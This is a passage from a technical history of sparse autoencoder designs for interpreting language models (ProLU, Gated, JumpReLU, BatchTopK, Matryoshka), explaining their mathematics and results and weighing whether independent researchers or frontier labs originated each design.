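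Learning the threshold is the hard part, because gradient descent relies on the slope of the loss, and for the threshold that slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a latent's scores on three tokens are 0.6, 1.2 and 3, and its threshold is 1. Raising the threshold to 1.01 changes none of the outputs, so the loss stays the same. Nothing changes until the threshold reaches 1.2, when the second output drops from 1.2 to 0.

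The usual workaround is a straight-through estimator. The network computes its output with the real step function but uses a made-up slope in place of the true one when computing gradients. Many such slopes are possible, and Taggart tried two. The first copies ReLU, so an active latent's gradients are computed as if a small increase in its bias raised its output by the same amount. The second, based on a common substitute for the slope of a step function, sets the slope with respect to the bias to $m$, so strong activations affect the threshold more than weak ones.

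Taggart found the second set of gradients by experiment and derived them only later. In the discussion under the post, Taggart still felt that part of the explanation was missing.

ProLU kept the L1 penalty. Taggart also tried a penalty on the square roots of the activations, which penalizes large activations less. *ProLU* reports 108 runs in three sets, using layer 6 of GPT-2, 16 latents for every dimension of the activations, and about 400 million tokens per run. At a given L0, the ProLU autoencoders damaged the model's predictions less than ReLU autoencoders with either penalty.

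To find out why, Taggart compared the designs on reconstruction error and L1, which training minimises, instead of L0. The plain ReLU design stayed on the frontier throughout. The invented gradients may therefore have helped partly by accident, by pushing the autoencoder towards a low L0, which was the real goal, though Taggart left the question open.

Taggart did this work without an employer. In a grant application on the funding site Manifund, Taggart wrote "The team is just me", listed no other funding, and asked for $9,000 a month in salary and $2,000 for computing. Neel Nanda, who by then led DeepMind's interpretability team, funded Taggart for up to five months, partly because of ProLU. Nanda disclosed that Taggart had gone through Nanda's MATS training programme about six months before. Taggart therefore counts here as an outside researcher, although one whom a lab employee had helped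 to train.

### The Gated autoencoder

DeepMind's team submitted its Gated paper on 24 April 2024, the day after Taggart's ProLU post, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced it on the Alignment Forum on 25 April. They can't have taken the idea from ProLU. Nanda said in the comments that the team had spent two weeks turning a blog post into a paper and rerunning all the experiments, and the paper's reference list includes a web page accessed on 14 April.

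Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the Gated autoencoder after discussing shrinkage with a colleague, Lewis Smith. Conversations with Romeo Valentin had also got the team thinking about k-SVD, an older dictionary method that Gabriel Goh had used on image networks. Like the Gated autoencoder, k-SVD works in two stages.

The design makes the same separation as TRec but gives each job its own calculation. A gate decides whether a latent is on:

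$$\pi(x) = W_{gate}(x-b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

A second path estimates how strong it should be, and the encoder multiplies the two results:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x)>0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x-b_{dec})+b_{mag}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 where it doesn't. The gate is another step function, so it has the same gradient problem as ProLU's threshold. The DeepMind team got round it with extra terms in the loss instead of an invented slope:

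$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}(f(x))\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i(x)) + \|x-\hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. It trains the decoder and the strength path, but its gradient can't pass through the step function to the gate. The second term, the L1 penalty, applies only to the positive gate scores. When a reader asked why the third term was there, Rohin Shah, one of the team, explained that the L1 penalty alone would close every gate. The third term measures how well the gate scores reconstruct the input by themselves, which trains each gate to open when its feature is present.

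The gate scores still shrink, but this does little harm. A gate score of 0.3 that should be 0.8 still opens the gate, and the other path supplies the strength. The subscript "frozen" means the third term uses a copy of the decoder that this term does not update. Otherwise, the shrunken gate scores would influence the dictionary's directions, and the team found that unfreezing the decoder made the results worse.

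A second full encoder matrix would give the autoencoder 50% more weights, so the team used the same directions for both paths. Each row of $W_{mag}$ is the matching row of $W_{gate}$ multiplied by a learned positive number $\rho$, so each latent needs only one extra scale and one extra bias. In their tests, this worked slightly better than two separate matrices.

Sharing the weights also turns the gate into a threshold. For one latent, write $s$ for the gate's score before its bias. The gate opens when $s + b_{gate} > 0$. The strength path computes $z = \rho s + b_{mag}$. Multiplying the gate's condition by $\rho$ and adding $b_{mag}$ to both sides gives

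$$z > b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$$

So the latent outputs $z$ when $z$ is above a fixed threshold, and 0 otherwise. This is JumpReLU with threshold $\theta = b_{mag} - \rho\, b_{gate}$, as long as $\theta$ is positive. For example, if $\rho = 2$, $b_{gate} = -0.5$ and $b_{mag} = 0.2$, the threshold is 1.2. An input with $s = 0.7$ gives $z = 1.6$, so the latent is on. An input with $s = 0.4$ gives a gate score of −0.1 and $z = 1.0$, so the latent is off in both versions.

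The DeepMind team knew this and cited Erichson and colleagues for the function. What they had invented was a way to train it.

### How well gating worked

The team tested the design on GELU-1L, a single-layer language model, and on the larger open-weight models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In typical settings, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders to reconstruct activations similarly well. On Gemma-7B, they did better at all but one of the sites in the model's main stream of activations and in the output of its MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately).

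Four of the runs on Gemma-7B's main stream at layer 20 show roughly how large the effect is. The model's normal prediction loss is 2.54.

| Design | L0 | Loss with the reconstruction in place | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 27.8 | 3.03 | 88% |
| ReLU | 46.4 | 2.89 | Over 99% |
| Gated | 15.6 | 2.94 | 98% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 2.79 | 99% |

With about 28 active latents, gating halved the added loss. The ReLU autoencoders even had larger dictionaries, with 196,608 latents against 131,072.

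The comparison at layer 6 was less clean. Only 5% to 39% of the latents in the ReLU autoencoders were alive, while most of the Gated autoencoders had over 90% alive. Some of the Gated design's advantage there probably comes from the ReLU autoencoders' dead latents, which a better training recipe might have revived.

The team found almost no shrinkage left in the Gated autoencoders. They compared the length of the reconstructions with that of the originals, allowing for the fact that any imperfect reconstruction should be a little short. Soon after publication, a reader, Sam Marks, found a mistake in the formula they used. The team corrected it, and the result hardly changed.

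The team tested whether removing shrinkage was enough to explain the improvement. They took a trained ReLU autoencoder for GELU-1L, froze its directions and let each latent learn a new scale and shift, much as Wright and Sharkey had done. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated design, so most of the gain must have come from better directions in the encoder and decoder. OpenAI's tests of TopK suggested the same.

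Human raters also judged whether 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B had a clear meaning, without knowing which design each one came from. The Gated latents scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06), and the team claimed only that the Gated latents were at least comparable.

### JumpReLU and the gradient of the average loss

Three months later DeepMind's team removed the gates. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent an explicit threshold $\theta_i$ and penalised L0 directly:

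$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{1}[z_i(x) > \theta_i]$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the latent's score, including its bias, and the sum counts the active latents. Rajamanoharan reasoned that the average loss over all possible tokens has a usable slope, even though the count on any single token doesn't.

On three tokens, moving a threshold from 1 to 1.01 will probably change nothing. Over a billion tokens, some scores will fall between 1 and 1.01, and the latent will turn off on those. The more scores there are near the threshold, the more the average loss changes. Turning the latent off on one of these tokens saves the penalty $\lambda$ and adds some reconstruction error, so the slope of the average loss is

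$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,z_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how densely the scores are packed at the threshold. The quantity $I_i(x)$ is the error that turning the latent off would add. It equals $2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$, where $d_i$ is the latent's direction and $\hat{x}$ includes the latent at half strength, because it is exactly on the borderline.

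If a latent has a direction of length one, reconstructs its feature perfectly and can't be replaced by other latents, its threshold $\theta$ settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent. Turning the latent off at the threshold adds an error of $\theta^2$, so the threshold rises while $\theta^2$ is less than $\lambda$ and falls while it is more. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5. At an activation of 0.4, the latent stays off because turning it on would remove only 0.16 of error and add a penalty of 0.25. At 0.6, it would remove 0.36, so the latent turns on and keeps its full value of 0.6. An L1 penalty of the same weight would have reduced that value to 0.475.

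In practice nobody can average over all possible tokens. DeepMind's training looks at a batch of $N = 4096$ and uses the ones whose scores lie within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|z_i(x)-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2}\big(I_i(x)-\lambda\big)$$

Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow to catch many tokens, but too wide a window includes tokens that have little bearing on the threshold. The team rescaled each model's activations to a standard size and found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models and layers. Windows with softer edges gave similar results.

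A programmer would implement DeepMind's method as a straight-through estimator, like ProLU, but its invented slope has a justification that ProLU's lacks. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and a score of 10 on some token. A small change in the threshold doesn't affect the latent's output on that token, so DeepMind's method leaves the token out when adjusting the threshold. ProLU's second version lets the token affect the threshold ten times as strongly as an equally important token with a score of 1. ProLU also kept the L1 penalty, which still pushed activations to shrink.

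In JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The decoder and the rest of the encoder learn only to reconstruct, as in TopK. The method needs no third loss term and can also train an autoencoder towards a chosen L0.

Its components also came from earlier work. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the activation function to TRec and the term "straight-through estimator" to a 2013 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others. They also cited Louizos, Welling and Kingma, who had earlier penalised L0 by taking the gradient of an average loss, though they applied it to a network's weights and had to add randomness to make it work. The DeepMind team contributed the connection to density estimation and the use of the method in a sparse autoencoder.

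### How JumpReLU compared with Gated and TopK

The tests used Gemma 2 9B, another Google model with public weights. The team trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents at three places in each of three layers, using 8 billion tokens for each autoencoder. At a given L0, JumpReLU damaged the model's predictions less than Gated did. It was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. It also took less compute to train than either, since TopK ranks the latents and Gated has extra terms to compute.

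Five people then each rated 81 latents, each from a different autoencoder, for a total of 405 ratings. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether a latent had mostly one meaning. The three designs scored about the same. With 135 ratings per design, spread over different layers and sparsity levels, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The team also had Gemini Flash, a closed Google model, describe 1,000 latents in each of 154 autoencoders and then predict each latent's activations from its description. The predictions were slightly better for JumpReLU than for Gated autoencoders, but their quality varied far more among latents of the same design than between the two designs.

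Compared with Gated, both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. There were fewer than 80 of them, under 0.06% of the dictionary, but they may partly explain JumpReLU's good scores. The team suggested that an autoencoder without such latents might not be able to do much better than Gated.

The DeepMind team described JumpReLU as a "mild improvement" over existing methods, which fits the evidence. The change from ReLU to Gated autoencoders in April had brought a larger improvement. The July paper reported results for only one language model, although the team mentioned similar preliminary results on the Pythia models. The team later used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its large public collection of autoencoders.

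DeepMind left ProLU out of these tests because OpenAI had already found that it reconstructed activations less faithfully than Gated or TopK at the same L0. OpenAI's result is evidence against the way Taggart trained ProLU, not against thresholds, since JumpReLU uses nearly the same function and matched or beat both Gated and TopK. ProLU's L1 penalty and invented gradients are the likely causes of its weaker reconstruction, but DeepMind's paper has no experiment that separates their effects.

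### Did these designs need a lab?

An independent researcher and a DeepMind team published the basic idea within a day or two of each other. Leo Gao commented on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement that OpenAI had been pursuing related directions, starting from similar intuitions about shrinkage. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, had tried a smoothed version of a threshold but got less clear results. The threshold function had been in the literature since 2014, and Wright and Sharkey had described the problem it could solve two months earlier, so several people could see what to try.

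Taggart called DeepMind's method similar to ProLU but different. On Manifund, Nanda called ProLU "highly similar" to the Gated work, which had reduced ProLU's impact. He also praised the idea as principled and said Taggart had correctly identified a flaw in how people trained autoencoders. In its paper, DeepMind's team thanked Taggart, whose parallel result had given the team more confidence in its own.

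Taggart was the first to publicly use a learned threshold in a language-model autoencoder, by one day. DeepMind developed the Gated loss and the gradient of the average loss, which made thresholds competitive. DeepMind therefore gets most of the credit if we judge by the versions that other researchers went on to use.

It is less clear that the lab's resources made those versions possible. DeepMind used far more computing power. Taggart's 108 runs processed about 43 billion tokens in total, on a small model, while the 154 autoencoders in the JumpReLU study processed about 1.2 trillion, with much wider dictionaries and a much larger model. Nanda thought that a shortage of computing power had held Taggart back, and wrote that such research is "much easier to do inside a lab", where there is also more engineering expertise. The JumpReLU paper's statement of contributions similarly credits Tom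 Lieberum's work on the training code with letting the team iterate effectively on a model with 9 billion parameters.

But most of that computing power went into testing. The experiments that showed which parts of the Gated design mattered used GELU-1L, a one-layer model. The JumpReLU settings worked on every model size the team tried, from single-layer models up, and the derivation behind them takes a page or two of calculus. None of the reported experiments needed a closed model's activations. The team used Gemini Flash only to help with the ratings, and an outside researcher could have used another language model for that.

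Of the three kinds of lab access, a job seems to have mattered most. Rajamanoharan had a salary, a shared codebase and colleagues who were thinking about the same problem, and could spend another three months on the Gated design and find a better way to train it. Taggart also planned to follow up ProLU, including by trying other ways to train the gates in DeepMind's design, but burnout, illness and a family member's cancer diagnosis interrupted the work, and there was no team to continue it.

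## How did outside researchers arrive at BatchTopK?

Gao and colleagues listed TopK's fixed count first among the limitations in their OpenAI paper. They thought that making every token use exactly $k$ latents was "likely suboptimal", and that ideally they would fix only the average number of latents per token.

They wrote that in June 2024. About six weeks later, on 20 July, Bart Bussmann posted a solution on the Alignment Forum that he had developed with Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda. Bussmann was independent and Leask was at Durham University. Both were MATS fellows supervised by Nanda, who worked at DeepMind, so the team included both outside researchers and a lab employee.

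The OpenAI team had already tried letting the number of active latents vary between inputs, but only after training. They replaced the fixed count in trained TopK autoencoders with a fixed threshold. The autoencoders then reconstructed their inputs about as well as TopK with the same average number of active latents when that average was below the training $k$, but worse when it was above. Bussmann's team instead let the number vary during training.

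### How BatchTopK works

An autoencoder trains on a batch of $N$ tokens at a time. TopK ranks each token's scores separately and keeps $k$ of them. BatchTopK puts all the scores in the batch into one ranking and keeps the $N \times k$ largest. If $z_i(x)$ is the score of latent $i$ on token $x$, then

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } z_i(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

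where the cut-off $\tau$ is the last score to make the list, the $Nk$-th largest in the batch. With 4,096 tokens, 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 scores out of about 50 million. The average is still exactly 32 per token, but each token can have more or fewer.

Suppose a batch has only two tokens, the autoencoder has four latents, and $k = 2$.

| Token | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
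|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0.9 | 1 |

Both methods keep four scores. If the latents' directions are at right angles and the scores are the correct activations, dropping a score adds its square to the squared error. TopK drops A's score of 3, which adds 9, and keeps B's 0.9, which avoids only 0.81. TopK's total squared error over the two tokens is 9.30, compared with 1.11 for BatchTopK.

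In the example, A's activations are much larger overall than B's. But in its experiments the team, like OpenAI, first scaled all inputs to a standard size, so tokens differed mainly in how that size was spread over the latents. A token that lies almost entirely along one direction needs one latent, while a token that mixes twenty features about equally needs many more.

### One threshold after training

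Ranking the whole batch together makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. If B shares a batch with a token whose scores are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the four largest scores are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. B now has three active latents instead of one, though B itself is unchanged. This would make it harder to study what a latent responds to. Training batches also mix tokens from many texts, whereas a researcher using the finished autoencoder may give it a single passage whose tokens have a lot in common.

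After training, the team therefore replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, the average of the cut-off over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

The cut-offs in the two small batches above are 1 and 0.2, so the threshold would be 0.6, and B would have two active latents regardless of what else was in the batch. The cut-off should vary much less in batches of thousands of tokens. In the team's tests, the fixed threshold did slightly better than the batch ranking. They explained that the ranking is a noisier version of the same threshold.

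A trained BatchTopK autoencoder is therefore a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all the latents share one threshold. DeepMind released its JumpReLU paper while Bussmann was finishing the post, which noted the connection. But the two designs are trained quite differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to estimate a gradient for each latent's threshold and choose a penalty weight. BatchTopK needs neither, because the ranking sets the cut-off and $k$ sets the average L0.

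The simpler method is less flexible. If one latent's meaningful activations are usually around 10 and another's are around 0.5, JumpReLU can learn a different threshold for each. A shared threshold might remove all of the second latent's activations or let through noise from the first.

The team also checked whether BatchTopK helped only by selecting larger scores. They applied BatchTopK to an autoencoder trained with TopK, and TopK to one trained with BatchTopK. Both combinations worked poorly, so the selection rule must affect what the autoencoder learns.

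### From forum post to workshop paper

In *BatchTopK*, Bussmann (2024) warned that the result "might definitely be a fluke" of the team's code or set-up. The team had run a single sweep of experiments on GPT-2 small and didn't plan to investigate much further. They shared the code and encouraged others to check the result on other models and with larger dictionaries.

In December, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) released a short paper, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, which a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had accepted as a poster. The paper extended their earlier work somewhat, adding a second language model, Gemma 2 2B, and a comparison with JumpReLU. They trained each autoencoder on one billion tokens of public web text, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 64.

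| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8 | 12 |
| Dictionary sizes | 3,072 to 24,576 | 16,384 |
| Against TopK | Better on both measures | Better on both measures |
| Against JumpReLU, reconstruction error | Better at every $k$ | Better at every $k$ |
| Against JumpReLU, damage to predictions | Less at every $k$ | Less only at $k = 16$ |

BatchTopK beat TopK at all three values of $k$ on both models. On GPT-2 small, the team also compared them at four dictionary sizes with $k$ fixed at 32. The team reports a win there too in the text, but claims only that BatchTopK was "largely" better in the chart's caption. The advantage over TopK is therefore fairly consistent, with perhaps an exception or tie at one size.

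The comparison with JumpReLU is less clear. On Gemma 2 2B with $k$ at 32 or 64, BatchTopK rebuilt the activations more accurately, but the model predicted text better with JumpReLU's reconstructions. JumpReLU's errors must have more often been ones that had little effect on the predictions. The team had to try different penalty weights to bring JumpReLU's L0 close to each $k$, so the two designs' sparsity did not match exactly. DeepMind had also trained its own JumpReLU autoencoders on eight times as many tokens, and a longer run might have changed the result.

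BatchTopK, like TopK, needs no search for a penalty weight. The team considered this an advantage, although researchers can also train JumpReLU towards a chosen L0.

### Do tokens need different numbers of latents?

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. When the team plotted this number for a BatchTopK autoencoder, some tokens had only one active latent and others had more than 80.

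There was also a small peak at the low end. The team attributed it to the marker that opens each passage, which is the same every time and carries almost no information about the text. TopK would still use 32 latents to represent it.

The marker is a good illustration, but it can't explain much of the improvement. It is one token in a full passage of 128, so saving 31 latents on it gives each of the other tokens about a quarter of a latent more, an increase of less than 1%. If the freed latents explain the lower error, most of them must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

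The team did not test whether people could understand the latents. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar. That is plausible, but their experiment with swapped selection rules shows that the two designs learn different things.

### Did the result hold up?

Later work suggests that BatchTopK's advantage over TopK was real. *SAEBench* compared seven designs on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. At L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK and then JumpReLU. At L0 between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared. Nanda co-authored *SAEBench*, so the check wasn't fully independent, but other people trained the autoencoders, and the dictionaries were four times as wide.

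The benchmark also reversed part of the workshop result. On the same layer of the same model, BatchTopK preserved predictions better than JumpReLU over a range that includes L0 values of 32 and 64. Their ranking seems to depend on dictionary size or training details, so neither result settles which design is better.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also compared the two designs, again at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and with one billion training tokens. One test measured how well a few latents could identify a known concept. The designs performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The suggested reason is that each JumpReLU latent can stay near its own correct threshold even when the overall L0 is too high. BatchTopK has to keep a fixed number of activations, so if $k$ is too large it keeps some that would be better left out.

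### Earlier and parallel versions

Makhzani and Frey had already selected activations across a batch in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014). Their new autoencoder, which followed their k-sparse autoencoder, kept each hidden unit's largest activations over a batch of images, such as the top 5%. Every unit was therefore active on some images in every batch, which prevented dead units. On handwritten digits, a classifier using its features had an error rate of 1.20%, compared with 1.35% for the k-sparse version. After training, they removed the constraint and used plain ReLU.

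*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) came even closer. It describes a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks. Some of the translation experiments ran faster if every expert received the same number of inputs, so an appendix describes a version in which each expert takes its highest-scoring inputs from the whole batch, with the number set so that each input goes to $k$ experts on average. The researchers also had the problem that an input's treatment depended on the rest of the batch, and solved it by learning a threshold for each expert to use after training.

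Both methods fix how often each unit is active. That would suit a language model poorly, because a latent for commas should be active far more often than one for Arabic script. BatchTopK fixes only the total for the batch, so some latents can be active more often than others. The two methods are precursors to BatchTopK's batch-wide selection and its switch to a threshold, but neither is the complete design. Bussmann and colleagues cited neither. Gao and colleagues cited the 2017 paper a few lines below their remark about fixed $k$, but as a possible way to reduce the compute needed for training.

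Kola Ayonrinde, also in MATS, published nearly the same design, called Mutual Choice, in November 2024. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats the problem as allocating a limited number of matches between tokens and latents. Mutual Choice gives the matches to the highest scores, wherever they occur. Ayonrinde also added a loss to help latents that were rarely active. On GPT-2 small, the design preserved the model's predictions better than TopK did at the same sparsity. The paper describes BatchTopK as concurrent and "closely analogous".

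Ayonrinde also noted that all these methods assume larger activations matter more. This is true by construction in the two-token example, but in a real model a weak activation might be important to the next prediction, and both TopK and BatchTopK would tend to discard it.

### How much did the invention depend on OpenAI?

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda were the first to describe the complete design for language models, and they relied heavily on OpenAI's published work. They took the TopK method from OpenAI's paper, which also clearly described the method's flaw. To make the comparison with TopK fair, they also copied the paper's auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, with the same number of latents and the same weight. But the paper was public, and so were the weights of both language models they used.

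The work also required little computing. If the first sweep covered every combination of four dictionary sizes and three values of $k$ for both designs, it took 24 runs and 24 billion tokens. Taggart, working alone, had used about 43 billion for ProLU. The change takes only a few lines of code, which flatten the batch's scores into one list, keep the largest and put them back in place.

The solution probably came quickly in part because Gao and colleagues had described the problem so precisely. Once they had written that the average count should be fixed instead of the count for each token, ranking the whole batch together was a fairly natural thing to try.

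Nanda was the team's only direct link to a frontier lab. He was also an author of the JumpReLU paper, so he knew of another way to let the count vary. Ayonrinde's paper has no lab employee as an author, which suggests that the idea did not require one. But the paper is weaker evidence than the near-simultaneous release of ProLU and the Gated autoencoder, because it appeared four months after Bussmann's post and came from the same training programme.

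## Who invented the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder?

TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK changed how an autoencoder chooses its active latents, but they did not remove the incentive for absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. The Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the reconstruction task by requiring the latents at the start of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

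Noa Nabeshima, working alone on a grant, posted the design in December 2024 with results from a tiny language model. About a week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, who also developed BatchTopK, posted a version for Gemma 2 2B under the same name. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) then combined the two lines of work. Bussmann and Nabeshima were joint first authors and tossed a coin to decide the order of their names.

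### Two versions of one idea

Bussmann's team said they had worked independently, and there is good reason to believe them. Bussmann replied under Nabeshima's post before the second post appeared, describing very similar work that was nearly ready and had sharply reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B. The two versions also differ in most details.

| | Nabeshima | Bussmann's team |
|---|---|---|
| Nested dictionaries | Ten per batch: the full one and nine of random size | Five of fixed size |
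| Sparsity | A logarithmic penalty | BatchTopK |
| Order of latents | Re-sorted in every batch by their contribution | Left alone |
| Language model | Four layers, trained on children's stories | Gemma 2 2B |
| Latents | About 25,000 | 36,864 |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 500 million |

Nabeshima did not know how to combine the idea with TopK, but Bussmann's version had in effect already done so. Nabeshima later lost confidence that the re-sorting helped.

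Bussmann built the second version and ran its experiments, Leask joined the early discussions, and Nanda mentored the team. They credited Tom White with first suggesting Matryoshka representations for sparse autoencoders, so the idea did not start with Nanda, the team's only frontier-lab employee. Nabeshima was the first to use the idea publicly, about a week before Bussmann's team, which developed its version independently.

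### Older nested representations

Nabeshima named two precursors. The first is nested dropout, which Oren Rippel, Michael Gelbart and Ryan Adams described in 2014. During training, it picks a random cut-off in a network's list of units and switches off every unit after it. The first units are rarely switched off, so they learn the most useful information, and later units add detail. Nabeshima's random dictionary sizes work much the same way.

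The second is Matryoshka representation learning, published in 2022 by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues from the University of Washington, Google Research and Harvard. They trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an image or a text, so that the first part of each list also works by itself. Their loss adds up the errors of several classifiers, each reading more of the list than the one before. Bussmann's fixed sizes follow this approach, and both versions of the autoencoder are named after it.

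Both precursors order information from coarse to fine and produce codes that users can shorten to save memory or time. Nabeshima and Bussmann's team instead used this ordering to stop specific latents from activating in place of general ones.

### A sum of nested errors

Number the latents from 1 to $M$ and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of dictionary sizes, the largest of which is $M$. The reconstruction from the first $m$ latents is

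$$\hat{x}_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The Matryoshka loss adds the errors for all the sizes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Each group of the first $m$ latents is called a prefix. In practice the loss also has a term that revives dead latents, and Nabeshima's version has a sparsity penalty for each prefix.

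In their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each prefix produces its own reconstruction, so latent 1 contributes to all five and latent 65,536 only to the last. Training therefore favours features that help on many tokens in the early latents, while the later ones can specialise.

The encoder runs only once per token. For each block of latents, the decoder adds the block's contribution to a running total and compares that total with the input. With five prefixes, this made training take about 50% longer.

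### Why the parent latent keeps firing

In the earlier example, "starts with S" is the general "parent" direction $p$ and "short" is the specific "child" direction $c$. Both have length one and they are at right angles, so the activation vector on "short" is $p + c$. The autoencoder has two latents, with the parent latent first, and prefixes of sizes 1 and 2. Each active latent adds a penalty $\mu$ to the loss. BatchTopK has no explicit penalty, but an active latent takes a place that another could have used, so $\mu$ can stand for the error that the other latent would have removed.

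| On the word "short" | Active latents | Error from latent 1 alone | Error from both latents | Plain loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child latents both active | 2 | 1 | 0 | $2\mu$ | $1 + 2\mu$ |
| Child latent has absorbed the parent | 1 | 2 | 0 | $\mu$ | $2 + \mu$ |

For a plain autoencoder, absorption lowers the loss by $\mu$, as before. The Matryoshka autoencoder also has to reconstruct the word from latent 1 alone. The squared error of that reconstruction is 2 if latent 1 is off, because all of $p + c$ is missing, and 1 if it is on, because only $c$ is missing. Keeping the parent latent active therefore lowers the total loss whenever $\mu$ is below 1. The child latent then only has to supply $c$, so its direction doesn't need to include $p$.

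If there are five prefixes, with the parent in the first block and the child in the last, turning the parent off would add an error of 1 to four reconstructions. So keeping it on would be worthwhile up to $\mu = 4$.

Absorption can also happen gradually. Shi and colleagues present a calculation in which the parent latent's activation on "short" is $1 - \delta$ and the child latent's direction is $c + \delta p$, without the usual fixed length. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, but the L1 penalty on "short" is $\lambda(2 - \delta)$. A plain autoencoder can therefore keep lowering its loss until $\delta = 1$, when the parent latent is off. Adding the error from the first prefix changes the loss to

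$$1 + \delta^2 + \lambda(2 - \delta)$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the parent latent keeps 90% of its activation. What remains of the absorption is the same size as the ordinary shrinkage from an L1 penalty.

### Was there a third inventor?

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the same 2025 conference as the joint paper, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) applied another Matryoshka autoencoder to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They worked at two universities in Warsaw. They also took inspiration from Kusupati and colleagues, and described the language-model paper as concurrent and independent.

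But their design nests the sets of latents selected for each input. It applies TopK several times to the same scores, doubling $k$ each time, and adds up the errors. The smallest set contains whichever latents score highest on that input, so no latent belongs to it permanently. The design is more similar to OpenAI's Multi-TopK, which adds the errors at $k$ and $4k$.

Nesting over $k$ would even encourage absorption on the word "short". With $k = 1$, a latent that combines $p$ and $c$ reconstructs the word perfectly, while separate latents leave an error of 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues were trying to improve the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. They reported a better balance than ReLU or TopK gave, with under 1% of latents dead. They mentioned absorption as a possible reason why their latents' directions overlapped but did not measure it. They came up with the name and the general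 idea of nesting independently, but their design differed from the one that Nabeshima and Bussmann's team shared.

Hans Peter and Anders Søgaard have a stronger claim. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, they used the same sum over prefixes, with an optional weight for each size, to make one autoencoder that users could cut down to several sizes without training each size separately. They said they had explored the idea independently and at the same time, but their paper appeared after both December posts and cites them. Their claim rests on their own account, whereas Bussmann's reply to Nabeshima gives some dated evidence of parallel work.

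### Nabeshima's experiments

Nabeshima first trained ordinary autoencoders with between 30 and 10,000 latents for a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the most similar latent often didn't respond to "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. In still larger autoencoders, general latents like this one could disappear, leaving only latents for particular words.

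Nabeshima then made artificial data from a tree of features in which a child feature could appear only with its parent. The ordinary autoencoder's parent latents switched off when their children were present. The Matryoshka latents followed the true features on most runs, though sometimes one or a few latents got stuck in a bad state.

Nabeshima trained both kinds of autoencoder on the TinyStories model, with about 25,000 latents and L0 values of 15, 30 and 60. At an L0 of 30, the Matryoshka autoencoder had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with the original latent for female words. The ordinary autoencoder's best match fired only on forms of "she".

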